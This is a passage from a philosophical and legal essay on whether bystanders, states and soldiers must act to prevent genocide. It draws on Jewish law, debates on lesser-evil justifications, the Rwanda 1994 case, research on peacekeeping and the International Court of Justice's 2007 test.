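It is less clear whom the rule protects. My Jewish Learning's *Responding to Genocide* explains that "neighbor" in the verse traditionally meant a fellow Jew, and that some versions of Maimonides' code refer to a Jew and others to any human being. The article favours the wider reading. Maimonides also changed an old saying, that whoever saves one Jewish life has saved a whole world, to cover any life. According to the article, a rule for individuals does not automatically apply to whole peoples, but it is appropriate to cite the rule in support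 of sending peacekeeping troops to stop a genocide.

Aryeh Klapper, an Orthodox rabbi, is more cautious in the Center for Modern Torah Leadership's *Is there a Mitzvah to Prevent Genocide?* (a mitzvah is a religious commandment). He thinks there is a plausible case, but not an unequivocal one, that Jewish law requires Jews to prevent genocide. Rabbi Chaim Brisker held that the duty to stop a pursuer belongs to the laws that bind all humanity. Individuals don't have to spend their lives preventing murders, so Klapper looks for a version of the duty that fits communities. He suggests that just as individuals must use honest weights and communities must set up fair markets, individuals must save a person from a pursuer and communities must save other communities from destruction. He would limit the communal duty to genocide, since he thinks it unrealistic to expect the United States to intervene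 whenever a government is cruel to its people.

Someone planning a mass killing could misuse a strong duty to prevent wrongs. As Klapper notes, Maimonides held that the whole city of Shechem was liable to death for failing to prevent the kidnapping and rape of Jacob's daughter Dinah. In Genesis, two of her brothers kill every man there. The planner could cite this against the 400 adults who did not stop the raid. But few people would want to execute someone who walks past the drowning child in Singer's pond, though doing so is terrible.

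### Steinhoff's denial

Steinhoff thinks that force against a genocide is sometimes permissible, but he denies any general duty to use it. People can take on such a duty, as mercenaries do when they sign a contract to defend a minority. If they then have to break the contract because far more people need them in another conflict, they owe the minority compensation. Steinhoff takes this as proof that the second conflict outweighed their duty without cancelling it. But a man who lets a stranger die because he would have lost an arm in the rescue owes no compensation, so Steinhoff concludes that the man never had a duty to attempt it.

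This test is not entirely reliable. A lifeguard who can reach either five swimmers or one owes the one nothing if she saves the five, although she would have had a duty to save him if he had been alone. Still, most people will agree with Steinhoff about the arm, whether or not they accept his test.

Steinhoff also attacks Tan's step from permission to duty. Tan sometimes writes that a murderous government forfeits its sovereignty and sometimes that the victims' rights override it. If the government forfeits its sovereignty through its own crimes, nothing follows about other states, which have committed no crime. Tan tries to avoid this by claiming that the victims' need removes the government's protection. But then a neutral state would also lose its protection whenever someone had to force it to help.

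Steinhoff illustrates the problem with a man called Jack, who throws a child into a dangerous river. Jill and Bill are nearby. Only Jill can swim, and Bill has a gun. The child will drown unless Bill forces Jill into the water, where she may die too. Steinhoff thinks this would violate her rights. If Jack could swim, Bill could force him in without wronging him, because Jack threw the child in. So Jack's crime removes some of his rights, but the child's need does not remove Jill's. This defeats Tan's argument, but the example works only because the river is dangerous for Jill. If the water were only knee-deep, she would have to wade in, and Steinhoff accepts that people must help when doing so involves little risk or burden to them.

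Steinhoff then considers a case in which the rescuer faces no risk. Joan is about to shoot Paul dead because she dislikes his nose, and Robert can save Paul only by killing her. Steinhoff uses the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between a claim, which puts someone else under a duty, and a liberty, which is only the absence of a duty. He argues that by attacking Paul, Joan loses her claim that Robert not kill her. Robert therefore gains a liberty to kill her but not a duty to do so, just as agreeing to a match permits a boxer to hit his opponent but does not oblige him to land a punch.

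This shows that there is no logical corollary of the kind Pattison describes, but Robert might have a duty for some other reason, such as Paul's right to life. Steinhoff answers that many states excuse conscientious objectors from military service, so it would be odd to insist that a pacifist must shoot Joan. He suspects that an ordinary aversion to killing might also excuse Robert. This is less convincing, because an army can usually replace a conscientious objector, but Paul has nobody except Robert. Steinhoff's argument also applies only to killing. If Robert could stop Joan by shouting at her, his dislike of violence would not excuse him for staying silent.

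In a much harder version, Joan is trying to kill Paul and 20 other people, and Robert's only weapon is a grenade that will also kill Joan's three-year-old daughter and an innocent bystander. Steinhoff points out that this is closer to a real war of rescue. If it is acceptable to kill two innocent people to save 21, then on Tan's and Pattison's view Robert has to throw the grenade. Steinhoff finds that implausible, because throwing it would kill two innocent people, while not throwing it would only let people die. He adds that many Western legal systems sometimes excuse or justify choosing the lesser evil, but that none of them requires it.

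### Must you turn the trolley?

Some philosophers do think that Robert should throw the grenade if he may. Frowe (2018), in *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming*, defends what she calls the Requirement Thesis, which is that a person who has a lesser-evil justification for harming some people to save others must ordinarily act on it. She applies it to the trolley case, in which diverting the trolley kills one workman instead of five people. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer (2022), in *Lesser-Evil Justifications*, set out her argument in three premises:

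1. People must minimise harm to others when they can do so without violating anyone's rights or bearing an unreasonable cost.
2. Diverting the trolley minimises harm without violating anyone's rights. It infringes the workman's rights, but justifiably.
3. The person at the switch bears no unreasonable cost.

Critics have attacked all three premises. Judith Jarvis Thomson came to believe that diverting the trolley does violate the workman's rights. Alec Walen and David Wasserman think that becoming a killer is too much to ask of anyone. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer side with Frowe on both points but reject the first premise.

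Frowe allows that the reasons for and against diverting the trolley could be exactly balanced, in which case the person at the switch may do either. She thinks this is rare. If five lives exactly balanced the workman's right, also saving a sixth person's leg would make diverting the trolley a duty.

Gordon-Solmon and Pummer answer that reasons can also be roughly balanced. A slightly higher salary would settle a choice between jobs at two similar law firms, but if you are torn between law and philosophy, a slightly higher salary in law probably wouldn't settle it. They think the choice between saving five people and respecting one man's right not to be killed is more like the choice between careers, so saving an extra leg, or even an extra life, need not settle it.

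They also describe how a permission could turn into a duty as the number of lives saved rises. In their model, if saving a certain number of lives makes it permissible to infringe a right, saving more than five times that number makes it a duty. The figures in the first two rows below are their illustrations. The third row applies the model to Robert, assuming the thresholds double when two people die.

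| Action | Wrong if it saves | Optional if it saves | A duty if it saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverting the trolley, which kills one person as a side effect | Fewer than 3 | 3 to 15 | More than 15 |
| Pushing a man in front of the trolley, so that his body stops it | Fewer than 100 | 100 to 500 | More than 500 |
| Throwing Robert's grenade, which kills two people as a side effect | Fewer than 6 | 6 to 30 | More than 30 |

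Robert would save 21 people, so he may throw the grenade or keep it, which is roughly Steinhoff's verdict. The verdict changes when the planner wants to kill a whole town. Suppose an army can save all 1,000 inhabitants but will kill 20 innocent people as a side effect. The threshold for permission is then 60 lives saved and the threshold for duty is 300, so the rescue is a duty unless it is too great a burden on the rescuers. If the army will kill 100 innocent people, the thresholds rise to 300 and 1,500, and the rescue is optional. So on this model the critics of the Requirement Thesis agree with Frowe about a large massacre that an army can stop precisely, but disagree with her when the massacre is smaller or the weapons are less precise.

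Other critics would leave more room for choice. Lillehammer (2023), in *Must we turn the trolley?*, also rejects Frowe's first premise, and defends the permission to leave the trolley alone with a separate argument from Frances Kamm. Gordon-Solmon (2023), in *How (and How Not) to Defend Lesser-Evil Options*, adds to the case for rough balancing, but also further supports Frowe's claim that the burden on the person at the switch is not too great. Joshua Gert distinguishes reasons that help to justify an act from reasons that help to require it. If the number of lives saved mainly helps to justify intervening, an army might have every reason to intervene and still do nothing wrong by staying at home. But it is hard to believe that someone at a switch who could save a thousand people would do nothing wrong by leaving it alone.

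The planner can also raise the count of innocent deaths by surrounding his soldiers with captives. *On the Morality of Killing Human Shields* (2026) argues that an attacker may discount the deaths of such captives to some degree. It rejects the idea that only the person using the shields is responsible for their deaths, and bases the discount on the benefits of a rule that allows it. If the 100 people the army would kill were all human shields and each counted for half, the threshold for a duty would fall from 1,500 to 750, and an army that could save the town would have to do so. A large discount is dangerous, since an army could then kill almost any number of captives and blame the planner.

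Some of the people in danger may not want to be saved by force. *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention* imagines a man in a lift whose enemy is sawing through the cable. A passer-by could shoot the enemy, but the man is committed to non-violence and refuses. Many people think the passer-by should respect his decision. But the members of a target group will rarely agree on whether to accept rescue. The paper proposes that rescuers may not justify harming innocent people by counting the benefit to those who refuse their help.

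Suppose an army could save 320 people but would kill 20 innocent people in the process. On Gordon-Solmon and Pummer's model, it has to act because it would save more than 300. If 30 of the 320 refuse, only 290 count, and the rescue becomes optional. If 261 or more refuse, fewer than 60 count, and the rescue is wrong even though as many as 59 people may still be asking for it. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer consider the objection that those who refuse owe it to the others to accept help, but they deny that there is such a duty.

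### What a rescuer must risk

The numbers in the table don't include the danger to the rescuer. In *The Rules of Rescue* (2023), Theron Pummer compares saving a stranger's life without losing anything with saving it and losing your legs. You must do it in the first case but not in the second. He thinks the stranger's need is a reason that would normally make the rescue a duty, but the loss of your legs prevents it from doing so. The rescue is still the better thing to do, unlike saving the stranger by crushing an unwilling person's legs. Pummer also counts sacrifices over a lifetime, so someone who faces one small demand after another may eventually refuse.

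Someone who may refuse to attempt a rescue is still not free to carry it out badly. Suppose you can save either one stranger or two others, at the same great sacrifice to yourself. You may stay at home, but if you make the sacrifice you should save the two. Pattison describes a similar choice for an American president considering an intervention in Angola. One tactic will probably kill ten American soldiers, while the other puts no Americans at risk but kills 1,000 Angolan civilians. Pattison thinks the president should choose the first tactic, and Steinhoff agrees if those are the only options. But he points out that the president could also stay out of Angola, so the example does not show that she must intervene.

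Soldiers might seem to be an exception, because they accept danger as part of their job. Pattison argues that anyone who enlists today can expect to take part in humanitarian missions. Steinhoff answers with a story about a Mexican actor who keeps ordering his bodyguards into gang fights to protect passers-by. A new bodyguard refuses, because he agreed to risk his life only for the actor. When the actor says that everyone knows about his habit, the bodyguard replies that the actor should have put it in the contract.

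Even a soldier whose contract covers rescue missions has a duty to follow orders, not to rescue. An American unit that had gone into Rwanda on its own in 1994 would probably have faced a court martial. So Pattison needs to show that leaders have a duty to order a rescue. Steinhoff doubts that there is such a duty even when five bodyguards could save 25 people and only one bodyguard would die. He thinks their employer may send them but does not have to.

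Fabre agrees that the risks to soldiers are serious. Training has to overcome their reluctance to kill, and she accepts the philosopher Ned Dobos's point that this damages a healthy moral reaction. She thinks this is too much to impose on unwilling conscripts, but that a state may enlist volunteers if it checks that they understand what they are agreeing to and helps them recover afterwards. Klapper is uneasy about relying on volunteers because he thinks it morally questionable to vote for a war in which neither you nor your children will have to fight. He writes that individuals have little if any obligation to risk their lives against a pursuer, but that a community may be obliged to risk the lives of some of its members.

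The philosopher John Lango called it a paradox that a state may have a duty to intervene although none of its citizens has a duty to fight. Steinhoff thinks this combination is illogical. If ten people see a man drowning and none of them has a duty to risk his own life, the ten together have no duty to save him either. If one of them forced another at gunpoint to swim out, he would violate that person's rights.

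A state with willing soldiers is in a different position from the ten people on the bank. If an intervention cost $10 billion and the state had 50 million taxpayers, each would pay $200, and only volunteers would risk their lives. Nobody would bear more than he is bound to bear or has freely accepted. Steinhoff concedes that a state may have a duty to intervene if it has willing soldiers and its citizens want the intervention. But he thinks the state would owe this to its own citizens, whose wishes it should respect, and not to the people facing death. That is hard to accept when the soldiers are ready to go, because on his view the state would have no duty if its citizens cared more about lower taxes, even though each of them could help save lives for $200.

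Steinhoff's other objection is that the money would save more lives elsewhere. He argues that an employer who can send his bodyguards to rescue either 25 people from gunmen or 70 people from drowning should choose the 70, particularly if the gunfight would also kill a bodyguard and two or three bystanders. He concludes that a state that wants to save lives should spend its money on food and medicine for the poor. Oberman has also argued that the chance to relieve poverty can make a war unjust. This fits his view that no war of rescue is optional, because a war that is unjust for this reason is forbidden. *Killing and Rescuing* reaches a similar conclusion from the rule that defensive killing must be necessary. It argues that killing some people to save others may be unnecessary if the rescuer could peacefully save different people from a different threat.

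Many people feel that stopping a genocide is more urgent than preventing the same number of deaths from hunger. Steinhoff finds no reason for this. He borrows an example from Victor Tadros, who asks you to choose between two roads home. On one, bandits will set their wolves on you, and on the other, wild wolves will attack you. You might slightly prefer the wild wolves, but a small difference in risk would change your mind. Steinhoff concludes that being a victim of aggression is not much worse than being a victim of nature. He also considers whether punishing the killers could add value, but replies that this value could hardly outweigh the deaths of innocent people whom the state could have saved instead.

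Steinhoff does not discuss the further harm that genocide may do by ending a people and its way of life. Still, the comparison with poverty is a strong objection to expensive wars, though it excuses only a government that spends the money on the poor. A government that neither sends troops nor buys medicine has failed by Steinhoff's own standard of saving the larger number, if its citizens could have afforded either.

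### Warning, refuge and refusal

These objections apply mainly to the use of armies. A warning needs no soldiers and puts nobody in the line of fire, and the people who receive it can decide for themselves whether to leave. It usually costs so little that the money could not save many lives elsewhere. Even a pacifist can telephone a threatened town. If the planner will kill anyone who betrays him, the danger to the caller may be too great for the call to be a duty, though making it would be admirable.

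Giving refuge is a greater burden. A family that hides a neighbour for a night may run little risk in one country and face execution in another. A state that opens its border has to house and feed the people who arrive, so Steinhoff could ask whether the same money would save more people elsewhere. But the state kills nobody by letting them in, and it can often recover some of the cost when they find work. If it sends soldiers to turn them back, it does more than fail to rescue them, and it needs a justification for using force to keep them within the planner's reach.

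An executioner who puts down his rifle stops doing harm, so his duty to refuse does not depend on a duty to rescue strangers. He must also accept a much greater sacrifice to avoid killing than a rescuer must accept to save someone. You may not drown a stranger to save your own legs, even though you may let him drown to save them. The Talmud tells of a man whose local governor had ordered him to kill someone or be killed himself. The sage Rava told him to accept death, because nobody could say that his blood was redder than the other man's. Many people would forgive a conscript who gave in to such a threat, but forgiving him does not imply that he had a right to shoot.

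Steinhoff and the defenders of a duty to intervene therefore agree on a good deal. Nobody may take part in the killing. A bystander who can save people with little sacrifice and without hurting anyone must do so, though it may be hard to say who should act when several people could. Anyone who has promised to protect the target group must keep the promise unless something more important prevents him. A government that decides to use force must not kill so many innocent people that the rescue is no longer worth it, and if two tactics are equally dangerous for its soldiers and save the same people, it must choose the one that kills fewer bystanders.

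## Which bystanders must act, and how sure must they be that acting will help?

The ferryman had to make the crossing partly because nobody else was there to do it. Now suppose that five ferrymen live along the river and all of them have heard about the soldiers. The planner again means to kill all 1,000 inhabitants of the town. Each ferryman can carry up to 400 people across before morning, so the five could save everyone by taking 200 each. But if each stays home because he assumes the others will go, the whole town dies, even though the job was not any one ferryman's in particular.

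### From a shared duty to a particular one

David Miller argues in *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* that when several people could help, the duty falls on the group, whose members must divide the work fairly. Each then has a duty of justice to do his share. The people in danger have a right to that share, and a third party may use reasonable force to make him do it. In Miller's example, a non-swimmer may threaten to throw a lazy swimmer's expensive camera into the sea if he won't go in after a drowning bather. Steinhoff objected to forcing Jill into a dangerous river, but Miller is discussing rescues that place little burden on the rescuer.

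The five ferrymen could quickly agree on who goes, but governments need a principle for deciding, and the obvious one is capacity. Pattison gives most weight to how effective an intervener is likely to be, and thinks the duty should pass to the next best candidate if the best one fails to act. This serves the victims well, but it sends the same few countries to every war and lets a state avoid the duty by neglecting its army. Miller says that someone who deliberately avoids places where he might have to rescue people is "something of a moral louse" but breaches no duty to those he might have saved. Fabre's duty to prepare is stricter and fits mass killing better, because governments can often see one coming.

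Singer thought distance made no moral difference. Miller replies that nearness usually brings other things that matter. A drowning person normally depends on whoever is close by, the two may meet face to face, and we take some responsibility for what happens in the space around us. He accepts that a drone operator who sees someone in danger through a camera might have the same duty from far away. In a mass killing, a neighbouring state is seldom the only one able to help, so the argument is weaker for it than for an embassy or garrison inside the country, where victims may be standing at the gate.

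Bauhn (2011), in *The Extension and Limits of the Duty to Rescue*, describes a child drowning in front of its parents, a lifeguard, the woman who pushed the child in, and an unrelated passer-by. He thinks everyone except the passer-by has a special duty. The parents have a tie to the child, the lifeguard took on the job, and the woman must undo the wrong she did. If none of them acts, the passer-by must, because the child will otherwise die. Bauhn calls this a duty of necessity.

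If a state helped the killers, that is a better reason to make it pay for a rescue than to let it carry one out. A government that armed the killers may still favour them, and the victims may have good reason to run from its soldiers. A promise of protection binds the person who made it even if someone else could do the job better, because people who trust it may give up other chances of escape. Serbian forces murdered more than 8,000 Muslims from Srebrenica, a Bosnian town that the UN had declared a safe area. In *Genocide*, Vetlesen (2000) draws on the Bosnian war to argue that third parties who know what is happening bear considerable responsibility.

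### When the others stay in bed

Suppose four of five ferrymen refuse to go, and the fifth could take 400 people, though his fair share is 200. Miller thinks justice requires him to take only the 200. He compares the case to Ben and Charles, two unrelated people who borrow Mary's car for the day and damage it. Each owes her half the repair bill, and Charles doesn't become liable for the whole bill if Ben refuses to pay. But Miller adds that the fifth ferryman will often have a humanitarian duty to save the others. On his view, nobody may normally force the ferryman to do so, and if he leaves those people behind, he is at fault but hasn't wronged them.

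Bauhn thinks the duty is limited by how much the rescuer must sacrifice, not by his fair share. If the fifth ferryman can take 400 people with little sacrifice, he must. This seems right. Miller worries that if the fifth ferryman had this duty and left the extra 200 people behind, they could seek compensation from him as readily as from the other four. But a court could make the four pay most of it, since they did nothing, and could make them reimburse the fifth for any extra trips he made. Bauhn and Miller disagree about who may complain and who may use force, but both think a decent person would go back for the others.

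### The rescuer who would do least harm

When rescuers must use force, it also matters how much harm each would do. *Necessity and Other-Defence* compares two readings of the rule that defensive harm must be necessary. On the agent-centred view, each person need only choose the least harmful of his own options. If Xavier can stop an attack by inflicting five or ten units of harm, he may inflict five, even if Yvonne could stop it by inflicting three. On the target-centred view, nobody may inflict more than three, so Xavier must leave it to Yvonne if she is going to act.

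The paper defends the target-centred view with an example built on McMahan's careful driver, whose car goes out of control towards a pedestrian. The pedestrian can save himself by blowing up the car and killing the driver. A rescuer can, and will, puncture the tyres, which would only injure the driver. Defence is meant to stop the threat, not to punish anyone, so it seems wrong for the pedestrian to kill the driver. By the same reasoning, a government has a reason to hold back its bombers while another government can stop the killing with a telephone call.

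But the second government must actually make the call. If it is able but unwilling, the bombing may again be the least harmful way of saving the victims, and the unwilling government shares the blame for the extra deaths. Often the first government cannot tell what the other will do. According to the paper, a victim may use more force than turns out to be necessary if he could not have known that a gentler rescuer was coming. Governments can usually find out more easily than a pedestrian can, because they can ask each other.

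### Being asked

In practice, a request often settles who should help. In *The Importance of Being Asked* (2000), the sociologists Federico Varese and Meir Yaish used data on people in Nazi-occupied Europe who had rescued Jews and people who had not. They found that people were much more likely to help if somebody had asked them. A man who knows in general that Jews need hiding places can leave the problem to others, but if a neighbour asks him to hide her cousin, the kind of personal encounter Miller describes, he has to answer.

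People in danger presumably chose carefully whom to ask, so some of those they asked would already have been unusually willing to help. The finding is still useful. Someone organising help for a target group should ask specific people for specific things, such as a room for two nights. A person who has not been asked should not conclude that his help isn't needed, since the victims may have been too frightened to ask.

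### Rwanda, 1994

In early 1994 about 2,500 UN peacekeepers under the Canadian general Roméo Dallaire were in Rwanda to support a peace agreement between the Hutu-led government and the mainly Tutsi rebels. On 6 April someone shot down the president's plane. Hutu extremists seized power and organised the killing of Tutsi and of Hutu who opposed them. They killed about 500,000 Tutsi, some three-quarters of the Tutsi population, in roughly a hundred days. Some estimates of the total death toll reach 800,000.

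In January an informant told Dallaire that extremists were training a militia to kill Tutsi and hiding weapons. According to a statement to the US House International Relations Committee, the UN told Dallaire to seek protection for the informant from the American, Belgian or French embassy, and all three refused. Dallaire also asked the three ambassadors to raise the preparations with the president. Miller thinks that a group of bystanders must first coordinate. The ambassadors did, but they decided not to raise the matter, apparently at the French ambassador's request.

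That winter Belgium pleaded for the peacekeepers to have the strength and authority to seize arms, according to Reason. The United States and Britain blocked attempts to reinforce them. After the killing began, about 1,000 French and Belgian troops flew in, evacuated foreigners and left. Human Rights Watch reports that the UN's members waited two weeks to act, then reduced the number of peacekeepers. Some of those who remained protected thousands of people on their own initiative. The United States also refused to jam the radio station urging Hutu to kill, according to E-IR's *The Moral Obligation to Intervene in Rwanda*. Power (2001), in *Bystanders to Genocide*, interviewed scores of participants in American decision-making and blamed self-serving caution.

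Several bystanders therefore had a duty to act, on different grounds:

| Ground | Who had a duty to act |
|---|---|
| Capacity | The United States, with its large airlift |
| Nearness | The peacekeepers, the embassies in Kigali and neighbouring states |
| Past contribution | France, whose diplomats had shielded the government from scrutiny |
| Special ties | France and Belgium, but to their own citizens, whom they evacuated |
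| Promise or official role | The UN and its Security Council |

E-IR argues that the duty to stop the genocide did not depend on special relationships, since we don't rely on thieves alone to respect property. France sent troops in June, but the operation also protected fleeing killers, whether or not France meant it to.

The common belief is that 5,000 well-equipped soldiers, the number Dallaire asked for, could have prevented most of the killing. Alan Kuperman, in *The Limits of Humanitarian Intervention*, calls this a myth. He estimates what the United States could have achieved in three ways:

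| Intervention | Tutsi lives saved | Share of Tutsi deaths |
|---|---|---|
| About 15,000 troops throughout the country | 125,000 | 25% |
| About 6,000 troops, away from the fighting between the two armies | 100,000 | 20% |
| Air power from neighbouring countries | 75,000 | 15% |

The estimate for the largest force assumes that President Clinton could not have known a nationwide genocide was under way until about 20 April, and that the killers had already murdered roughly half of their eventual Tutsi victims by then. It also assumes that the force and its equipment weighed about 26,550 tons, which would have taken 33 days to fly in at 800 tons a day. Some troops could have started work earlier, and Kuperman thinks they could have ended the large massacres 25 to 35 days after the order.

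In *Shame*, the historian Alison Des Forges (2000) rejected Kuperman's account. She wrote that American officials knew by 8 April that extremists with a genocidal agenda were claiming power, that soldiers had been killing Tutsi for two days, and that the violence was not confined to the capital. Months earlier, a CIA study had projected half a million deaths if violence resumed. She also thought Kuperman exaggerated the speed of the killing. Kuperman replied that her own book put the deaths in the first two weeks at "hundreds of thousands". He added that the CIA study had set out three scenarios, and that her newspaper article of 17 April had not raised the prospect of genocide.

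The date affects the estimate less than this exchange suggests. By Kuperman's figures, about 300,000 Tutsi were still alive in late April, and half of them died later. If Clinton had ordered the largest intervention on 8 April and it had still taken 25 to 35 days, it would have ended the large massacres between 3 and 13 May. It could therefore have saved at most about 150,000 people instead of 125,000.

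It matters more whether the soldiers already in Kigali could have stopped the killers. Des Forges cites Belgian military records of peacekeepers deterring killings when they had permission to use their weapons. Angry phone calls from foreign governments twice made the organisers halt attacks on hundreds of Tutsi sheltering in a hotel. Kuperman replies that Hutu forces in the capital outnumbered the evacuation troops five to one. He also thinks the killers held back in front of foreigners only because they hoped to avoid an intervention, so they might have killed faster once they knew one was coming.

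Neither Kuperman nor Des Forges can prove what would have happened. But the calls to the hotel needed no airlift, and Kuperman estimates that even his least ambitious plan would have saved 75,000 people. He denies that his estimates excuse inaction, and he agrees with Des Forges that the failure to strengthen the peacekeepers before April is very hard to defend.

### Does intervention usually work?

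Rwanda is a single case, but *United Nations Peacekeeping and Civilian Protection in Civil War* (Hultman, Kathman and Shannon, 2013) examines many, using monthly figures on UN personnel and on civilians deliberately killed in African conflicts from 1991 to 2008. As the UN sent more troops and police, both governments and rebels killed fewer civilians. The researchers called the effect substantial for missions with several thousand troops and several hundred police. Larger numbers of unarmed military observers were associated with more killing.

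In an article for the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum, the same researchers reported that civil wars with no UN troops averaged almost 22 combat deaths a month, while those with 10,000 UN troops averaged about six. These figures cover fighting between armies, so they don't show how many people a mission would save from a massacre.

Voeten (2013), in *Does Peacekeeping Reduce Violence Against Civilians*, points out that the UN may send more troops after an unusually violent month. If 500 people died in March, troops arrived in April and 50 died in May, the killing might have fallen without them. He thinks the researchers' many tests largely deal with this problem. Blocq (2014), in *The Effectiveness of Peacekeeping during Civil War*, notes that police appeared more than ten times as effective as troops, and asks whether this is because they work in towns, where people are more likely to report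 killings.

Most of these missions had the host government's agreement. The U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Peace Operations*, a review of research, finds mixed evidence on whether such missions help prevent mass atrocities. It links success to large numbers of troops, early deployment, impartiality and the host country's consent. A government that is planning the killing is very unlikely to consent to a mission that could stop it.

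Matthew Krain studied military interventions during genocides and politicides, which are mass killings of political opponents. Demagogue's *Genocide and Statistics* (2005) quotes his conclusion that the only overt interventions that appeared to reduce the killing were those that challenged the perpetrators. A challenge by even one state or organisation made escalation less likely, and each additional challenger reduced the likelihood further. Impartial interventions did not help. Impartiality makes more sense when two armies are fighting than when one is killing unarmed people, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the museum's review. Krain's result may also overstate the benefit of intervening, because governments probably prefer to challenge killers whom they expect to beat.

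Less demanding measures may also work. Krain's *J'Accuse!* (2012) examined genocides and politicides from 1976 to 2008 and found that public condemnation by Amnesty International, the Northern media and the UN's human rights commission significantly reduced the severity of the killing. The World Peace Foundation's *The Pistol on the Wall* is more sceptical of atrocity prevention as a whole, arguing that atrocities were already declining before governments adopted policies to prevent them and that knowledge about which tools work is still weak.

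### Could a promise of rescue cause more killing?

Kuperman also thinks that promising to rescue threatened groups can encourage them to start rebellions they would otherwise avoid. Economists call this moral hazard, as when an insured driver takes less care. His main example, described in the Carnegie Council's *Should We Stop the Next Genocide?* (2010), is Kosovo, a province of Yugoslavia where ethnic Albanians took up arms in 1998, hoping to draw in Western states. Fewer than 2,000 people died in the first year, but Kuperman says Yugoslav forces killed 10,000 Albanians in the eleven weeks after NATO intervened.

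The order of events doesn't prove that the bombing caused those deaths, because the Yugoslav government may already have been planning to expel the Albanians. Krain found no general tendency for challenges to perpetrators to make matters worse. But he studied killings that had already begun, so his result cannot show whether the hope of rescue leads to more rebellions.

Defenders of intervention say that a credible threat deters planners, but a promise of rescue may also encourage groups to rebel. *The Road to Hell?* (Kydd and Straus 2013) presents a formal model of this dispute, and a simpler calculation shows why the number of extra rebellions matters. Suppose that ten groups would rebel without any promise of rescue, and that each rebellion would lead to a massacre of 10,000 people, or 100,000 in all. A promise that halves the deaths in each massacre saves lives overall only if fewer than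 twenty groups rebel in total.

Kuperman proposes that outsiders announce they will stay out if the group provoked the violence and the state's response is roughly proportionate. A planned mass killing is never proportionate, so this rule would not excuse a bystander who ignored one. Going further and abandoning everyone whose leaders had rebelled would be a mistake, because most of the victims would have had no say in the rebellion. Refusing to help would punish them for other people's choices.

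### How sure is sure enough?

In *When Humanitarianism Hurts*, the historian Stephen Wertheim doubts that a duty to stop genocide can be combined with any weighing of consequences. If there is such a duty, he argues, states must act however badly it may turn out. Adding "if they are able" doesn't limit the duty much, because powerful states could almost always stop a genocide if they gave up everything else. He thinks that if we ask what can be done with reasonable sacrifice, we are being prudent, not obeying a duty.

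Many ordinary duties also depend on whether acting is likely to help. A doctor must treat her patient, but not with a drug that will probably kill him, and it would be odd to conclude from this that she has no duty to treat him. Wertheim is right that no sharp line separates a reasonable chance from a hopeless one, but a bystander can still estimate the chances and judge whether the case is borderline.

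Suppose that an intervention has a 40% chance of averting 100,000 deaths and a 10% chance of provoking the planner into killing 50,000 more people, and that it will certainly kill 1,000 people. The expected number of lives saved is 40,000 − 5,000 − 1,000 = 34,000. If the chance of success is only 5%, the expected result is 5,000 − 5,000 − 1,000, a loss of 1,000 lives. At 6%, the expected gains and losses are equal. An intervention that will probably fail can therefore still be worth attempting, if only the number of deaths matters.

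Who dies does matter, among other things. If the 1,000 are volunteers, they accepted the risk. If they are members of the planner's death squads, they are liable to the force that stops them. If they are innocent people killed by the intervener's bombs, then on Gordon-Solmon and Pummer's illustrative figures he may act only if he saves at least three people for each one he kills as a side effect. If he would save more than fifteen for each, he has a duty to act, unless the rescue asks too much of the rescuers. The next table applies those thresholds to expected numbers. It subtracts the 5,000 deaths expected from provocation from the expected number saved, then compares the rest with the 1,000.

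| Chance of success | Net lives saved | Expected lives saved for each innocent person killed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 34,000 | 35 | Duty |
| 15% | 9,000 | 10 | Optional |
| 7% | 1,000 | 2 | Wrong |
| 5% | −1,000 | 0 | Wrong |

If the chance of success is 7%, intervening is better by the simple sum but forbidden under the thresholds, and it becomes a duty only above 20%. These figures are invented, and a real government would have to guess them all, but they show that someone who cares about who does the killing should want a better chance of success than someone who considers only the number of deaths.

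The sum also leaves out opportunity cost, meaning the good that the same resources could do elsewhere. Suppose a health programme can save a life for $5,000. It could save 34,000 people for $170 million, or two million for the price of a $10 billion intervention. On this comparison, very few wars of rescue are worth fighting. In *Killing and Rescuing*, Oberman argues that peaceful rescues elsewhere count as a reason not to kill, and a University of Edinburgh report of a talk he gave explains one step in his argument. If a rescuer could save a victim now by killing her attacker, or wait a few minutes and save her without killing anyone, the goal of saving her immediately does not justify killing. Oberman then asks whether the goal that justifies killing must be saving this particular person, or could simply be saving a life.

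Bauhn's work suggests a reply. He imagines someone who passes a drowning child while hurrying to post money that will save ten starving people. Somebody else could send the money, but only the passer-by can save the child, so he should stop. In the same way, many donors could pay for medicine, while perhaps only one state has soldiers close enough to stop a massacre. But Bauhn thinks the larger group should come first if no other donor would pay. The reply therefore works only if someone else will pay, and many people still die of diseases that are cheap to prevent.

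This objection mostly doesn't apply to measures that take little effort or money. A telephone call with a 1% chance of delaying an attack long enough for 500 people to escape saves five people on average. The caller doesn't need to be confident that it will work, but should consider whether it could expose an informant or hasten the attack. Sending an army requires much better evidence that it will help, because it kills people and uses money that could save others.

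People die while governments wait for evidence that acting will help. Kuperman estimates that the killers in Rwanda murdered more than 15,000 people a day during the first two weeks of the genocide. Naomi Kikoler, writing for the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum (2022), argues that nobody should demand stronger evidence for measures against atrocities than for measures serving other important aims, or treat a lack of evidence as an excuse for inaction. A government unsure about sending troops can meanwhile warn the target group, open its border, condemn the planner by name and move its aircraft closer. It can call the aircraft back if the reports turn out to be false.

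## What does the law require?

The law does not allow a government that suspects a foreign ruler of planning genocide to wait for proof before it acts. More than 150 states have joined the Genocide Convention of 1948, and in Article I they "undertake to prevent and to punish" the crime. For nearly sixty years it was unclear how much this promise required of a state outside the country where the killing took place. The International Court of Justice, the UN court in The Hague that settles disputes between states, answered that question in 2007, in a case Bosnia brought against Serbia over the war of the 1990s and the massacre at Srebrenica.

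### The 2007 test

In paragraphs 430 and 431 of its judgment, the Court held that the duty is one of conduct, not result. A state must use all the means reasonably available to it, and it breaks the duty if it manifestly fails to take measures that were within its power and might have helped. How much it must do depends on its capacity to influence the people likely to commit the genocide, which is usually greater if the state is near the scene or has strong political or other links to those people. The duty begins as soon as the state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide.

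The Court held that a state cannot excuse itself by proving that its own efforts would have failed, because several states together might have succeeded. Otherwise, each of the five ferrymen could justify doing nothing because he could not save the whole town alone.

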